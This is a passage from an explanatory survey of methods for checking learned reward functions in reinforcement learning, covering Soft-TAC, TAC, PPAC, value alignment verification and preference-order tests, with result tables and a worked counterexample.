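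Soft-TAC differs from the usual cross-entropy loss mainly in how it treats large mistakes. Suppose a person mislabels a pair, and the reward correctly puts the two returns 4.5 apart. The cross-entropy loss pushes the gap towards the wrong answer with a gradient of magnitude 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. With k = 1, Soft-TAC's gradient has magnitude 0.0005. A few bad labels therefore do less damage under Soft-TAC, but it also does little to correct a large mistake when the label is right.

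Muslimani and colleagues proved that, as k grows, random label errors don't change which reward is best, provided some reward can fit all the correct labels and each pair's label is right more than half the time. This would help in Xing's example, where the majority is right about every pair of answers but a Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A. The correct order has an expected TAC of 0.39, compared with 0.25 for the Bradley-Terry order. But if most people misjudge a pair, Soft-TAC learns the wrong order for that pair.

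| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Environment's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

Only the difference in Gran Turismo, a racing game, was statistically significant. The labels there came from lap times, and the method learned a single weight, for progress along the track. In a second racing test, the researchers labelled trajectories as more aggressive or more timid, and Soft-TAC produced agents with clearly different driving styles. In Reacher and Hopper, where six or seven people had rated the behaviour, both learned rewards did far worse than the environment's own reward.

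If a reward was trained to maximise TAC, a high TAC on the same comparisons shows only that the training worked. An evaluator needs new comparisons to test the reward, preferably including behaviour from agents trained on it.

### Comparing policies of rising quality

A set of comparisons may contain only good and bad behaviour, with little in between. Wang and colleagues try to fill this gap with the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). They assume that the preferred trajectories all come from one optimal expert and the rejected ones from a single worse policy. The method has five steps:

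1. Use the preferred trajectories to estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the expert. The algorithm alternates between finding values that rate the expert's actions above the current policy's and shifting that policy towards highly rated actions.
2. Train a starting policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Improve this policy repeatedly by multiplying the probability of each action by exp(Q(s, a)/c) and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. A larger c means smaller steps. Keep several policies from along the way.
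4. Run each policy from the starting states in the data and calculate its average return under the candidate reward.
5. Compare the order of these returns with the order in which the method produced the policies, using Spearman's rank correlation, and average over the starting states.

With five policies, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.9. The evaluator produces the policies only once and can then use them to score any number of rewards.

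Wang and colleagues compared PPAC with TAC on the rewards for which STARC gave noisy distances.

| Reward | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Shaped copy | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.0 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

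PPAC ranked the rewards in the intended order, while TAC separated only the last one from the rest. But TAC's trajectories came from only two policies, a fully trained agent and a half-trained one, so any reward that ranked the first above the second scored 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a more varied set, which might have let TAC detect the bonuses too.

A constant reward scores −0.94 rather than near 0 because DoorKey ends when the agent reaches the goal, so a positive constant gives slower agents more reward. A constant of −1 would favour faster agents and probably score close to 1. Wang and colleagues state that adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its PPAC, but that can't be true in tasks like this one.

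### How far can we trust the generated order?

The five policies are useful only if they are ranked correctly, and the ranking depends on the estimated values. If those values were exact, they would also determine the reward, because the reward for an action is its value minus the discounted average value of the next state. But Wang and colleagues call recovering the exact reward an ill-posed problem. Because of partial identifiability, the estimate is probably one of many that fit the expert's behaviour.

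Exact values wouldn't guarantee the right order either. A small example contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that every step raises the true return from every state. Suppose a robot can stop in the hall for a return of 0 or go to the kitchen, where it either loads the dishwasher for 10 or drops the cup for −10. The expert always loads the dishwasher. The starting policy goes to the kitchen half the time and drops the cup there 99% of the time, so its average return is −4.9.

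With c = 10, one step raises the share of trips to the kitchen to 73% but lowers the share of dropped cups only to 93%. The step increases trips to the kitchen because the expert would succeed there, but this robot usually fails, so the average return falls to −6.3. PPAC would then penalise the true reward for correctly ranking the second policy below the first. An evaluator can check for such cases by asking people to compare videos of a few of the generated policies.

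The assumption of an optimal expert is also hard to meet with real comparisons, because a preferred trajectory is only known to be better than the one it was compared with. If the owner compares only the desk with the floor, PPAC treats going to the desk as expert behaviour and produces policies that use the desk more and more. Both the true reward and a reward that puts the desk above the dishwasher rank these policies correctly.

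In the experiments, the experts were agents trained on the known true reward, so the assumption was close to true. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that limited data can make the value estimates unreliable. They also describe a high PPAC as necessary but not sufficient for a good reward, because it covers only the kinds of situations that appear in the trajectories.

### Tests with a yes-or-no answer

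Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a reward is acceptable. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a test for robots, similar to a driving test. A robot passes if, from every state, its policy loses no more than a chosen amount of the human's reward. The aim is to ask as few questions as possible while limiting how often a bad robot passes or a good one fails.

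An exact test of alignment is possible if the robot always acts optimally under its own reward, and if both its reward and the human's are weighted sums of the same known features. The robot is then aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the human's. In the one-step cup task, this can be tested by asking whether the robot values the dishwasher above the desk and whether it values the dishwasher above the floor. How it compares the desk with the floor doesn't matter, so a robot that reverses the human's ranking of those two still passes, although a distance or a TAC would penalise it.

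Both comparisons must be strict, because a robot whose reward is 0 everywhere has no reason to choose or avoid the dishwasher. Watching a robot's actions in a given environment also can't establish exact alignment, since an indifferent robot may happen to choose correctly. However, Brown and colleagues show that a tester who can design the environments needs only two to verify alignment across an infinite family of them.

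The human tester's reward is the ground truth in this test. If the tester can't write it down, Brown and colleagues suggest inferring it from the tester's answers to questions and generating the test from the inferred reward, which then stands in for the reference reward.

Knox and MacGlashan (2024) take a different approach, on which Muslimani and colleagues based TAC. In lecture slides on the same subject, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls a reward perfectly aligned if it ranks all outcomes, including gambles, as the people concerned do. Ranking a single pair wrongly therefore proves that a reward is misaligned. Seven published driving rewards failed a test of this kind, which compares a crashed car with a parked one.

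Knox and colleagues suggest a way to find such pairs after training. The evaluator takes a trajectory in which the agent shows undesirable behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and computes the return of each version. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. These tests need only a few judgements that everybody shares, so they are hard to dispute, but passing them is weak evidence that the reward is right about less obvious cases.

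### Where the circularity goes

| Method | What it relies on instead of a reference reward | How a wrong reward can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices | The user's other choices | The user makes the same mistakes in both sets |
| TAC | A person's ranking of trajectories | The ranking is wrong, or the set is too narrow |
| PPAC | Expert trajectories and values estimated from them | The expert isn't optimal, or the data leave out situations that matter |
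| Value alignment verification | The tester's own reward, written or inferred | That reward is wrong, or the environment changes |
| Preference-order tests | A few preferences that everybody shares | Nobody thinks of the pair that would expose the error |

When the judgements come from real people, most of these methods remove the benchmark loop, in which one reward function both labels the training data and grades the result. Researchers often reintroduce this loop. The Hungry-Thirsty rankings and the PPAC experts came from known rewards or scores. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compute TAC against the environment's own reward.

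A model can also supply the preferences in place of a person. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes candidate rewards, and an alignment coefficient filters them before any agent trains on them. The coefficient uses preferences from a vision-language model that compares the trained agents, with a human giving feedback on the best one. A reward that shares the vision-language model's mistakes will pass the filter more easily.

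Shared mistakes also matter when every judgement is human. If a learned reward and a TAC ranking come from the same person, and that person doesn't notice when the robot scratches the cups, the reward can get a perfect score without penalizing scratches. PPAC has the same weakness if the candidate reward was learned from the expert's own trajectories. Agreement is better evidence when the reward and the judgements used to score it come from different sources, so somebody who didn't label the training data should do the ranking.

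Random mistakes are easier to handle. If a person gets a share e of the comparisons wrong at random, and there are no ties, the expected TAC of every reward is multiplied by 1 − 2e. An evaluator can estimate this factor by having two people judge the same pairs separately. If both make mistakes at the same rate, the TAC between their answers is about (1 − 2e)². A value of 0.64 would mean each person is wrong about 10% of the time, and even a perfect reward would score only about 0.8. Mistakes that both people make would raise their agreement, so the evaluator would underestimate the error rate.
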